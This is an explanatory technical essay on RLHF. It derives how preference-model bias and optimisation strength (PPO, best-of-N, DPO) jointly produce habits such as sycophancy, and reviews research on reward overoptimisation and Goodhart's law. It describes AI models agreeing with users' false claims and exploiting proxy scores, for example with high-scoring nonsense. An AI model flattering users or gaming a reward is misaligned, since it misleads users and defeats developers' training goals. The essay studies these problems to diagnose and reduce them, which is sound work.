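# Separating preference-model bias from optimisation effects in RLHF

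## What happens in RLHF, and where can an unwanted behaviour enter?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that are easier to recognise than to define, such as helpfulness or a suitable tone. Most people can read two answers and pick the better one. RLHF turns many such choices into a numerical score, then adjusts the model so that its answers score higher.

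Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the approach to work from 2017 in which people compared clips of software agents playing Atari games. OpenAI used it in 2022 to train InstructGPT to follow instructions, and then to train ChatGPT. The InstructGPT recipe is still the textbook version, but leading developers now run many more rounds of training. RLHF is now one part of what they call post-training, alongside supervised fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics.

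Models trained with RLHF often have unwanted habits. They may agree with a user who is wrong, which researchers call sycophancy, write far more than the question needs, or give nearly the same answer every time. The score is the most obvious source of such a habit, but it could also come from the people who made the comparisons, the way the developers trained the model to raise the score, or the model before RLHF began.

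### One question, from base policy to trained model

Suppose a user asks, "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, so which other buildings can astronauts see from there?" A good answer corrects the false premise, while a sycophantic one accepts it and names other buildings, such as the pyramids.

RLHF starts from a model that can already answer questions, called the base policy. Developers usually make one by taking a model trained to continue web text and fine-tuning it on questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability, and in RLHF the action is a whole answer. Each time the base policy gets the Great Wall question, it draws an answer at random from a distribution. Suppose 70% of these answers correct the user and 30% go along with the mistake.

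Developers then sample pairs of answers and show them to raters, who pick the better one. InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts for this stage. Many newer datasets use an AI model as the judge instead of a person. Either way, the label records only which answer won, not by how much or whether the rater liked its facts, tone or formatting.

From these labels the developers train a preference model, which many papers call a reward model. It is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. The standard way to fit it is the Bradley-Terry formula:

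P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are two answers to it, and r(x, A) is the preference model's score for A. The sigmoid function, σ, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and equal scores give 50%. If raters choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one in 62% of comparisons, the score that fits their choices is about 0.5 higher for the agreeing answer, because σ(0.5) is about 0.62. Training minimises −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)), averaged over the dataset, so the loss is largest when the preference model scores the losing answer much higher than the winning one. Because the formula uses only the difference between scores on the same prompt, adding 10 to the score of every answer to the Great Wall question would change no prediction. We therefore can't tell which of two answers is better from a score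 of 3 on one prompt and 2 on another.

The last stage changes the policy itself. The usual objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_base)

where π is the policy in training, π_base is the base policy, y is an answer drawn from π, and E is an average over prompts and answers. KL(π ‖ π_base) is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the old one. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_base(y|x)) over answers drawn from π, in units called nats. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π puts weight on answers that the base policy would rarely give. The coefficient β sets the price of that movement. Its inverse, η = 1/β, is the optimisation strength. (Some papers write β for what is here η, so that a "larger β" in them means harder optimisation.)

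If the policy could take any shape at all, this objective would have an exact solution, which Lambert derives:

π*(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · e^(η·r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Z(x) only rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Each answer keeps its base probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. If every agreeing answer in the Great Wall example scores 0.5 more than every correcting one, the share of agreeing answers rises from 30% to 41% with β = 1, and to 76% with β = 0.25. That 76% is well above the raters' own mild preference for agreeing answers, which was 62 to 38.

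β is an imperfect measure of optimisation strength, because multiplying every score by some factor has the same effect as dividing β by that factor (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Bias Substitution*). Two preference models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still lead to different policies at the same β.

### PPO, best-of-N and DPO

Real systems reach for higher scores in several ways, and three of them come up constantly in research on RLHF.

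Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the classic choice, works in a loop. The current policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the preference model scores them, and the algorithm subtracts the KL penalty. Another network, the value function, predicts at each token (a word or piece of a word) how much reward is still to come. The advantage, A, is the reward received minus this prediction. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens with a negative one. To stop a single batch from moving the policy too far, it maximises min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A), where ρ is a token's new probability divided by its old one and ε is a small number. Once ρ has moved by more than ε in the desired direction, that token stops contributing to the update. Clipping limits the size of one update, whereas the KL penalty limits the total distance from the base policy.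 Newer related methods such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drop the value function and compare each answer with other answers to the same prompt. Lambert notes that KL penalties have become less common with the turn to reasoning training, where many set-ups switch them off.

Best-of-N leaves the model's weights unchanged. It draws N answers from the base policy, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. N sets the optimisation strength. If every agreeing answer outscores every correcting one, the user gets a correction only when all N samples are corrections. For N = 4, the probability of this is 0.7 to the fourth power, or 24%, so the user gets agreement 76% of the time (by coincidence, the same figure as for β = 0.25). Only the ranking of the answers matters, so stretching the scores makes no difference. Best-of-N also has no learning rate, value function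 or gradient that could go wrong, but it has to generate and score N answers for every one it delivers.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does away with the separate preference model. Its starting point is the exact solution above, rearranged to give the score in terms of the policy: r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_base(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The Z term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is a loss that applies directly to the policy:

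−log σ(β log[π(winner|x) / π_base(winner|x)] − β log[π(loser|x) / π_base(loser|x)])

Developers can minimise this loss on a stored set of comparisons, without sampling new answers or scoring them. Lambert stresses that DPO still fits an implicit preference model, which is the log ratio inside the loss. Because the same network serves as both preference model and policy, fitting one trains the other. This makes faults harder to trace than with PPO or best-of-N, where developers can test the preference model on its own before any optimisation happens.

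### Four places where a behaviour can enter

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sorted RLHF's problems by stage: the human feedback, the preference model, the policy, and the joint training of preference model and policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, judged that the evidence on sycophancy still "does not cleanly disentangle causes".

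A particular habit could come from the raters, the fitting of the preference model, the optimisation or the base policy. Casper and colleagues class the base policy's influence as a problem with the policy, but it belongs in a separate category here because developers can change the base policy without changing anything else.

An unwanted behaviour can first enter through rater bias, a systematic tendency to prefer a feature that should not count. A rater who believes, as many people do, that the Great Wall is visible from space will mark the correction as the error. Another rater may not know, and may choose the friendlier answer because checking takes time and the job pays per comparison. Casper and colleagues list common misconceptions and piecework pay among the causes of rater bias. They also describe how comparisons can hide how much more one option is worth than another. Suppose option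 A is always worth 1 to a rater. Option B is worth 10, but the rater notices this only 40% of the time and otherwise values it at 0. B averages 4 on the rater's own valuations, yet A wins 60% of the comparisons. AI judges have biases too; Lambert mentions a preference for long answers and for text that resembles the judge's own output.

Fitting error is a difference between what the preference model scores highly and what its raters prefer. It can occur even if the raters make no mistakes. Suppose most users in the dataset said things that were true, so answers that opened with "You're right" usually won, deservedly. A preference model trained on these comparisons may score the phrase itself highly, even in answers to the Great Wall question, where it does not belong. Casper and colleagues regard fitting error as a fundamental limitation of RLHF, because many different scoring functions can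 fit the same comparisons, even with unlimited data, and correct labels don't guarantee that training finds the intended one. Rater bias and fitting error together make up preference-model bias. Both affect the policy in the same way, by giving it a wrong score.

Casper and colleagues give a more drastic example of optimisation. Without a KL penalty, language models trained with reinforcement learning often end up producing nonsensical text that scores well. Raters never preferred such text. The preference model had not been trained on comparisons that included it, so its scores for it were arbitrary, and a strong enough search found the high ones. One can fairly call this a fitting error as well, but it is harmless as long as the policy stays near the answers that raters saw.

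Other effects of optimisation do not depend on a faulty score. DPO's loss rewards a widening gap between winner and loser, and Lambert describes how the probability of both can fall as long as the loser's falls faster. The lost probability moves to other answers, possibly ones that appear nowhere in the comparisons. PPO code commonly divides each answer's loss by its number of tokens, which makes a token in a long answer count for less than a token in a short one. Lambert says this convention is missing from the formal derivation. Changes in behaviour that arise in these ways are optimiser artefacts, meaning that the training algorithm produces them although neither the score nor the stated objective calls for them.

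The last place an unwanted behaviour can enter is the base policy. Web text is full of replies that take a question's premise for granted, and a model trained on it may do the same. If the base policy in the example accepts the user's premise 99% of the time instead of 30%, most pairs that reach the raters will contain two agreeing answers, so the comparisons will provide little information about corrections. Even with a perfect preference model, best-of-4 could return a correction only when at least one of the four samples contained one, which happens about 4% of the time. The base policy can also distort what the preference model learns to reward. Casper and colleagues give the case of a model whose answers sound confident mostly when they are correct. The preference model learns to score confidence highly, and optimisation then reinforces confidence whether or not the answer is right.

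### Why the source decides the remedy

If the raters share a misconception, collecting more labels from them will make the preference model reproduce it more exactly. The developers need raters who know the subject or have the time and tools to check facts. If the labels were right but the preference model learned an accidental pattern from them, better raters won't solve the problem. Comparisons that break the pattern would help, for instance ones that include answers that open with "You're right" and then endorse something false. So would new labels on the policy's current answers.

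If the preference model's scores are sound near the base policy and go wrong only far from it, developers can raise β, stop training earlier, choose a smaller N or collect labels on answers further from the base policy. If the optimiser causes the behaviour, they need to change the algorithm or its code. If the base policy almost never corrects anyone, it needs different fine-tuning data before preference optimisation starts, because reweighting answers has little effect on those that hardly ever occur.

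Developers who notice that their preference model favours long answers can edit the score by hand, subtracting a penalty for length. But surface features such as length, confident wording and agreement tend to be correlated, and Lamparth and colleagues argue that suppressing one can shift the optimisation onto another, which they call reward bias substitution.

Weakening the optimisation is the easiest remedy to misread because it reduces the unwanted behaviour in nearly every case. In the Great Wall example, raising β from 0.25 to 1 cuts agreement from 76% to 41%. This drop doesn't show that over-strong optimisation was to blame, because the preference model's score is biased towards agreement exactly as much as before. Weaker optimisation also loses some of the benefit of what the preference model got right.

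## What does it mean to blame the preference model or the optimiser?

Blaming the preference model for a habit means claiming that the habit would be rarer if developers had used a different score and changed nothing else in training. Blaming the optimiser means claiming that the habit would be rarer with a different algorithm or optimisation strength. Both claims compare the actual policy with a hypothetical one, so testing them requires a second training run or a way to predict its result. Such predictions are possible for the standard RLHF objective because it has an exact solution.

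### How a score changes behaviour

In that solution, an answer's new probability is proportional to its base probability times an exponential of its score:

π_η(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · e^(η·r(x, y))

To follow one behaviour, let g(y) be 1 for answers that show it and 0 for all others, so that the average of g is the behaviour's rate. After optimisation the rate is E_base[g·e^(ηr)] / E_base[e^(ηr)]. Subtracting the original rate leaves

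rate after − rate before = Cov_base(g, e^(ηr)) / Z, where Z = E_base[e^(ηr)]

The covariance is positive if the answers that show the behaviour tend to carry larger weights e^(ηr) than other answers to the same prompt. Shapira and colleagues derived this form to study sycophancy, but it holds for any bounded feature of an answer. When η is small, e^(ηr) is close to 1 + ηr and Z is close to 1, so

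rate after − rate before ≈ η · Cov_base(g, r)

For a yes-or-no behaviour with base rate p, this covariance equals p(1 − p)·Δ, where Δ is the reward gap, the mean score of answers that show the behaviour minus the mean score of those that don't. Under weak optimisation, the behaviour spreads if answers that show it score higher on average. How fast it spreads also depends on how often the base policy shows it. With Δ = 0.5, the rate initially climbs by 8 percentage points per unit of η if the base rate is 20%, but by about half a point if the base rate is 1%.

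Shapira and colleagues also trace the gap back to the raters. If the raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and the preference model fits them perfectly, Δ equals the average log-odds with which raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one. (The log-odds of a probability q are log(q / (1 − q)).) This average can be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose four in five agreeing answers beat a correction 70% of the time, while the rest are so crass that they win only 2% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 56% of comparisons, but Δ is about −0.1 because the crass answers lose so heavily.

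Raters' choices may also not follow the Bradley-Terry formula. In one four-answer example from the same paper, the raters' average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32, but the best-fitting scores have a gap of −0.07. More labels would not fix this error, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data.

### Why the two causes have no fixed shares

Suppose the base policy agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time. Suppose also that all agreeing answers share one score and all correcting answers share another. Optimisation then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(η·Δ). With Δ = 0.5 and η = 3, the multiplier is 4.48, which raises the odds from 0.25 (0.2/0.8) to 1.12 and the rate of agreement from 20% to 53%.

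| Reward gap Δ | Agreement at η = 1 | Agreement at η = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 53% |
| 1 | 40% | 83% |

In log-odds the rule is simpler still:

log-odds after = log-odds before + η·Δ

The gap and the optimisation strength enter only as a product. If either is zero, the other has no effect, however large it is.

This makes it impossible to say what share of the sycophancy comes from each cause. Suppose a developer raises the gap Δ from 0.5 to 1 and η from 1 to 3, and agreement climbs from 29% to 83%. If the gap changes first, it adds 11 percentage points and η then adds 43. If η changes first, it adds 24 points and the gap then adds 30. Averaging over the two orders would give each cause a single share, but only by convention, and the developer could not use those shares to predict what would happen if she corrected only one cause.

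Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling η, so a gap of 0.5 at η = 2 and a gap of 1 at η = 1 both produce 40% agreement. A study that finds a gap of 0.5 in one preference model and 1 in another therefore hasn't shown that the second is more biased, since its scores may just be more spread out. Bradley-Terry training gives scores a natural scale, but developers often rescale them before optimising. It is safer to divide the gap by the typical spread of scores within a prompt, or to compare policies at the same KL divergence from the base policy.

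Best-of-N follows a different rule. Let U(y) be the share of base answers to the prompt that score no higher than y. An answer beats N − 1 rivals with probability U(y)^(N−1), which leads to the best-of-N version of the covariance result:

rate after − rate before = N · Cov_base(g, U^(N−1))

As Shapira and colleagues point out, this formula describes best-of-N sampling exactly (barring ties), whereas training only approximates the exponential one. It depends only on how answers rank, not on the size of the gap between their scores. If every agreeing answer outscored every correcting one by just 0.01, best-of-16 would raise agreement from 20% to 97%, while the exponential formula at η = 3 would raise it to only 20.5%. More realistically, the scores of the two groups overlap. If a random agreeing answer outscores a random correcting one 62% of the time, best-of-2 raises agreement to 24%. Best-of-N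 and PPO can therefore produce quite different rates from the same preference model even when both work correctly.

### When rare answers reverse the direction

The small-η result depends on average scores, but the highest scores matter more as η grows. Shapira and colleagues show that the slope of the rate at any η is the covariance between g and r under the policy at that η, and this covariance can change sign as the policy shifts.

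Swapping the groups in one of their counterexamples gives a worrying case. Every correcting answer scores 1. Nine in ten agreeing answers score 0, and the tenth, which is unusually warm and fluent, scores 5. The agreeing answers average 0.5, so the reward gap is −0.5, and anyone who checks only the averages will conclude that optimisation should reduce sycophancy. At first it does, with agreement falling from 20% to 19.3% at η = 0.16. Agreement then rises, passing 20% again at about η = 0.3 and reaching 59% at η = 1, where nearly all the agreeing answers are of the warm, fluent kind.

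The reversal can also go the other way. If agreeing answers score slightly higher on average but a few corrections score exceptionally well, stronger optimisation can eventually favour the corrections. Predicting behaviour under strong optimisation therefore requires estimating the upper end of the score distribution in each group, which takes far more samples than estimating an average.

### Comparisons that a study can make

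To measure the preference model's contribution, researchers can retrain with a corrected score while keeping the base policy, prompts, algorithm and η fixed. The difference in the behaviour's rate between the two runs is the effect of preference-model bias at that η. This effect depends on η. In the example with Δ = 0.5, removing the gap cuts agreement by 9 percentage points at η = 1 and by 33 percentage points at η = 3.

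"Corrected" needs a definition. A score that matched what the raters actually prefer would remove fitting error and keep rater bias, while a score that matched what well-informed raters would prefer should remove both. Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower correction that aims only to stop optimisation from increasing sycophancy. It subtracts a penalty λ from every agreeing answer:

λ = (1/η) · log(m₁ / m₀)

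where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(ηr) over the base policy's agreeing and correcting answers. (If the result is negative, no penalty is needed.) This returns agreement to its base rate and otherwise keeps the policy as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the uncorrected solution. When scores are constant within each group, λ is just Δ. In the example with the warm, fluent answers, λ at η = 1 is 1.76, although the gap in averages was negative. A correction that works at one η can therefore fail at another.

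Corrections also tend to change more than their target. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, using GRPO with and without a length penalty. Under the heaviest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, fell from 56% to 41%, and the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed at the base policy's level, so the damage came from the penalty and not from RLHF alone. This is good evidence about the effect of editing the score, but weaker evidence about the effect of length bias, because the edit redirected the optimisation towards other features. An edit can also change the spread of the scores, which amounts to changing η, so Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the size of the scores before and after.

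To measure the effect of optimisation strength, we instead keep the same score and lower η or N. As in the Great Wall example, a fall in the unwanted behaviour doesn't by itself rule out the preference model as a cause. The shape of the curve of the behaviour's log-odds against η is more informative. By the exponential formula, its slope equals the reward gap among the current policy's own answers. The curve is straight if this gap stays constant and bends upward if the gap widens as the policy moves, as happens when rare high-scoring answers become common.

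Researchers can detect an optimiser artefact by comparing the trained policy with the ideal solution for the same score, base policy and η. They can estimate how often the ideal solution would show the behaviour, without any training, by sampling many answers from the base policy, weighting each by e^(ηr) and computing the weighted share that shows it. This works at modest η, but at high η a handful of answers carry nearly all the weight and the estimate becomes unreliable. The method also requires knowing the effective η after any rescaling or clipping of the scores.

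With Δ = 0.5 and η = 3, the ideal agreement rate is 53%. If the trained policy agrees 63% of the time, neither the score nor the objective explains the extra 10 percentage points. If it agrees 40% of the time, training did not reach the ideal rate, perhaps because it stopped early.

The training curves are unlikely to reveal either. Shapira and colleagues prove that a policy π falls short of the objective's best possible value by (1/η)·KL(π ‖ π_η). If the policy with 63% agreement is otherwise identical to the ideal one, it falls short by only 0.007, which would be hard to notice when the two kinds of answer differ in score by 0.5.

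### Selection on an unbiased but noisy score

Suppose a preference model makes random errors that favour no kind of answer. True quality is normally distributed across answers with variance 1, and the score equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with variance 1. The answer chosen by best-of-16 then has a score about 2.5 above the average, but its true quality is only about 1.25 above the average.

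The score has variance 2, so its standard deviation is 1.41. The highest of 16 normal draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score is on average 2.5 above the mean. Half of the score's variance comes from quality, so on average half of any high score does too.

The score overestimates the winning answer by 1.25 points even though the preference model overrates no type of answer. Selection alone causes this, because an answer is more likely to win if its noise is positive. A proxy score that exceeds the gold score is therefore not evidence of rater bias or a broken optimiser. Selection still improved true quality, and it would do so even if the noise had variance 4, though the gain would drop to about 0.8.

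However, noise can change behaviour if one kind of answer has more of it. For example, agreeing and correcting answers could have the same average score, so that the reward gap is zero, but a standard deviation of 1.5 among agreeing answers and 1 among corrections, perhaps because the preference model is less reliable on flattery. With normally distributed scores, agreement would then rise from 20% to 32% at η = 1 and to 75% at η = 2.

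### Errors that depend on quality, and errors with heavy tails

Independent, normally distributed noise is the benign case. Researchers have studied worse cases under the name Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let the error depend on quality. If quality has variance a, error has variance b and their covariance is c, then selecting answers with a high score s leaves an expected true quality of about

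s · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

They prove that harder selection keeps improving quality as long as quality varies more than the error does. When that condition fails, the fraction can turn negative. Suppose a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, meaning that the preference model overrates bad answers the most. The score again has variance 2, and best-of-16 again returns an answer with a proxy score near 2.5, but its true quality is now about 0.6 below average. The two cases have identical score distributions, so nobody could tell them apart without an independent measure of quality.

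It isn't enough for the errors to average zero at every level of quality. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe a preference model that scores very good and very bad answers accurately but is noisy on middling ones. Under hard enough selection, the winners are middling answers with lucky noise, and true quality levels off instead of continuing to rise. (They put that level at the overall average. With the normal noise in their example it works out at one standard deviation above it, which is still a ceiling.)

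Their main result concerns heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the chance of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Suppose a share 1/t³ of the base policy's answers score above t. A new policy could give a total probability of 1% to answers that score above 1,000. This would raise the average score by at least 10, with a KL divergence from the base policy of about 0.15 nats. If the new policy instead gave a total probability of one in 100,000 to answers that score above one million, the average score would still rise by at least 10, but the divergence would be only 0.0003 nats. If the share above t were e^(−t), either policy would have a divergence of about 10 nats.

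With heavy-tailed scores, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence from the base policy, while nearly all of its answers remain those of the base policy. No choice of β prevents this. The exponential formula also fails, because Z is infinite and the objective has no maximum. Kwa and colleagues note that they prove only that such policies exist, not that training finds them.

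The same contrast appears when we keep only the answers that score above a threshold and then raise the threshold. If the error is independent of quality and has light tails, the expected quality of the remaining answers grows without limit, provided that quality has no upper bound. If the error has a much heavier tail than quality, expected quality falls back to the base policy's average, because extreme scores then almost always come from extreme errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of the strong form by pairing the largest heavy-tailed errors with the lowest quality. Selection then drives true quality to its minimum. It does so faster when the error's tail is somewhat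 less heavy, so the harm doesn't depend only on how heavy the tail is.

One response is to replace the KL penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL as a limiting case and can penalise large increases in an answer's probability much more heavily. In the example above, the order-2 Rényi divergence is about 11.5 nats for the first policy and 18.4 for the second, while the KL divergence is almost zero for both. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, a fixed limit on Rényi divergence also limits how far the score can rise. They also bound the score under best-of-N. Going from N = 16 to N = 256 multiplies that bound's growth term by 1.4 for normal tails and by 4 for one moderately heavy tail in this class. These bounds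 apply to the proxy score, so they limit the damage but don't guarantee that true quality improves.

Kwa and colleagues tested for heavy tails in two open preference models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On answers written by Llama 7B-chat, the larger model's scores looked roughly normally distributed. On random strings of tokens, the smaller model's scores did too, while the larger model's were ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring gibberish found nothing worth exploiting: a policy that used the best string 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and gain less than 0.03 points. Zhang and colleagues cite this paper for the claim that heavy tails arise in preference-model scores, but its measurements are mostly evidence against that claim, and their own experiments relied on artificially heavy tails and deliberate attacks on the score. Tests of two small models in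 2024 are weak evidence about current ones. Still, Kwa and colleagues conclude that the decline in true quality seen in overoptimisation experiments probably comes from errors that depend on quality.

### Does optimisation create biases or only amplify them?

Shapira and colleagues write that optimisation pressure "can amplify but does not create these biases", and that the source must therefore lie in the learned score. Their theory supports a version of this claim, in which any change in the rate of agreement must come from some difference between the scores of agreeing and correcting answers. If those scores have the same distribution under the base policy, neither the ideal solution, at any η, nor best-of-N changes the rate. The results of their best-of-N experiment also moved in the direction predicted from the measured score gaps.

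But the preference model's scores can be noisier for one kind of answer than the other without being biased in the ordinary sense of a higher average. Strong optimisation still more than triples the rate of agreement in that case. One can say that the bias was latent in the score's errors, but a developer who measured a reward gap of zero before training would reasonably say that optimisation had created it.

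Amplification can also look like creation because the base policy gives almost any answer some tiny probability, which optimisation can make large. The exponential formula gives no probability only to answers that the base policy could not produce. An ordinary evaluation would never find a habit that occurs once in a million answers, but if those answers score 5 points above the rest, the habit's rate rises to 77% at η = 3. The score is also least trustworthy on answers that rare, since the raters probably never saw one.

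Tracing a bias in the score back to the raters requires further assumptions. Shapira and colleagues analyse a preference model with unlimited data and capacity, and they acknowledge that real ones have neither. With finite data, a reward gap may come from fitting error, so the policy can be sycophantic even if the raters are unbiased. Their analysis also holds the score fixed, but many developers collect new comparisons as the policy changes, so earlier optimisation affects which answers the next preference model learns from.

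Finally, the theory lets the policy choose its distribution of answers for each prompt separately, whereas a real network uses the same weights for all prompts. Suppose agreeing answers score higher than disagreeing ones when the user is right, as they should, and the two score the same when the user is wrong. The ideal policy agrees more often with correct users and as often as before with mistaken ones. A network might instead learn to agree with everyone. By the definitions used here, that spillover is an optimiser artefact, because neither the score nor the objective rewards it. Retraining the preference model on better labels about mistaken users might not remove it.

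## What does optimisation do when the true score is known?

To find out whether optimisation makes answers better or only raises their scores, researchers need an independent measure of quality at every stage of training. Collecting one from people is expensive, because a smooth curve takes very many labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by using a large preference model in place of people. Their experiment treats this model's score, called the gold score, as the truth, and the researchers can compute it for any answer.

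### A preference model in place of the raters

Gao and colleagues ran the experiment at OpenAI on GPT-3 models. They followed the InstructGPT recipe, except that a gold model replaced the human labellers. This gold model was InstructGPT's own preference model, which has 6 billion parameters. A base policy generated pairs of answers to the same prompts, the gold model scored both, and the higher-scoring answer always won. This produced 100,000 noise-free comparisons, a tenth of which the researchers held back for testing. On the rest they trained new preference models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a single proxy, using best-of-N or PPO, and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score. Afterwards they shifted the scores so that the base policy's average was zero, and rescaled the gold score to a variance of 1.

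Rater bias cannot occur here, because the rater's judgement is correct by definition. If the gold score falls while the proxy score rises, the proxy must differ from the gold model on the answers that optimisation found, which is fitting error. Faulty PPO training could in principle also lower the gold score. But Gao and colleagues saw the gold score climb, peak and then fall with both PPO and best-of-N, and best-of-N changes no weights.

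### The fitted curves

They plotted the gold score against d = √KL, the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. There is a good reason for the square root. By the exponential formula, a small η raises the average score by about η·Var(r) at a cost of about η²·Var(r)/2 nats, so the gain is proportional to √KL. The gold score R then follows two simple formulas:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

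PPO: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β are fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient of the same name. Each curve peaks where its derivative is zero. The derivative is α − 2βd for best-of-N and α − β log d − β for PPO.

| | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β·e^(α/β − 1) |
| d at which the whole gain is gone | α/β | e^(α/β) |

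With best-of-N, the gain in true score falls back to zero when d reaches twice its value at the peak, or four times the KL divergence there. With PPO, this happens at e times the peak value of d, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, which is about 6 nats, and then tested it up to N = 60,000, or 10 nats. It predicted the new data well, which is better evidence than a good fit to the data used to choose it. The PPO formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small values of d. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, although the score eventually grew roughly in proportion to d.

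Gao and colleagues also suggest what the two constants mean. Selection on unbiased noise, as in the previous section, makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score but never makes it fall. They attribute the difference in initial slope to this kind of error, and the later decline, which β controls, mostly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For instance, longer answers might really be better across the range of lengths in that data, and the proxy might keep rewarding length well beyond it. This interpretation fits the curves, but they did not test it by measuring the two kinds of error separately.

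### How far does best-of-N move the policy?

For best-of-N, Gao and colleagues calculated the KL divergence from a standard formula:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

Best-of-N multiplies an answer's probability by N·U^(N−1), where U is again the share of base answers that score no higher. The KL divergence is the average of this factor's logarithm, log N + (N − 1)·log U, over the winning answers. A winner's U is the largest of N uniform random numbers, so log U averages −1/N and the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. At N = 16, this is about 1.84 nats.

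The derivation assumes that no two samples tie. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is in general only an upper bound. Suppose a prompt has just two possible answers, each with a base probability of one half. As N grows, best-of-N approaches always returning the better answer, so its KL divergence from the base policy never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats at N = 16 and grows without limit.

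The formula's error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the base policy's most likely answer. If no answer has a probability above one in 100,000, the formula is off by at most 0.005 nats at N = 16. It is therefore safe to use for answers of a paragraph or more at ordinary values of N. It fails when answers are short or N is so large that the same top answer appears repeatedly among the samples. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, such errors would stretch the horizontal axis and change the fitted constants but could not turn a rising gold score into a falling one.

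Using KL divergence to compare algorithms is a more serious problem. PPO needed far more divergence than best-of-N, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways that affect neither score and still add to the divergence. Comparing policies at equal KL divergence therefore makes sense within one algorithm, but not between PPO and best-of-N. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. PPO started with a wider gap between the scores but reached a higher peak gold score.

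### Proxy size, data and the KL penalty

Larger proxies did better. For PPO, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Because β appears in an exponent, small changes in it have a large effect on the peak gold score. With illustrative values of α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the gold score peaks at 0.74, after 55 nats. If β falls to 0.08, the peak rises to 1.25 and comes at 245 nats.

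More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times changed almost nothing, while training on four times as many comparisons made a clear difference, as we would expect if the proxies lacked information rather than training time.

A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started from a higher gold score. But the gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Only two sizes were compared, which is too few to establish a trend.

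The KL penalty result is the most relevant to whether the optimiser is to blame. Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in most of their runs. When they varied it, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, not on the penalty. A penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score, so in effect it worked like early stopping. Lambert says the penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL divergence, but these runs do not support that claim. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be sensitive to the training settings.

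### Putting noise back into the labels

Human labels are much less consistent than the gold model's. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with open models and, in some runs, flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between raters. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. The gold model had 7 billion and came from the AlpacaFarm project, described below.

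They reproduced the rise and fall of the gold score. With best-of-N, which they could run only up to N = 12,500, or 8.4 nats, the fall was hard to see unless they randomly flipped some labels. Flipping increases fitting error by making each label less informative. A label that is wrong a quarter of the time carries at most 0.19 bits about the gold model's choice, compared with 1 bit for a clean label. Random flips don't introduce rater bias, because they favour no feature of an answer.

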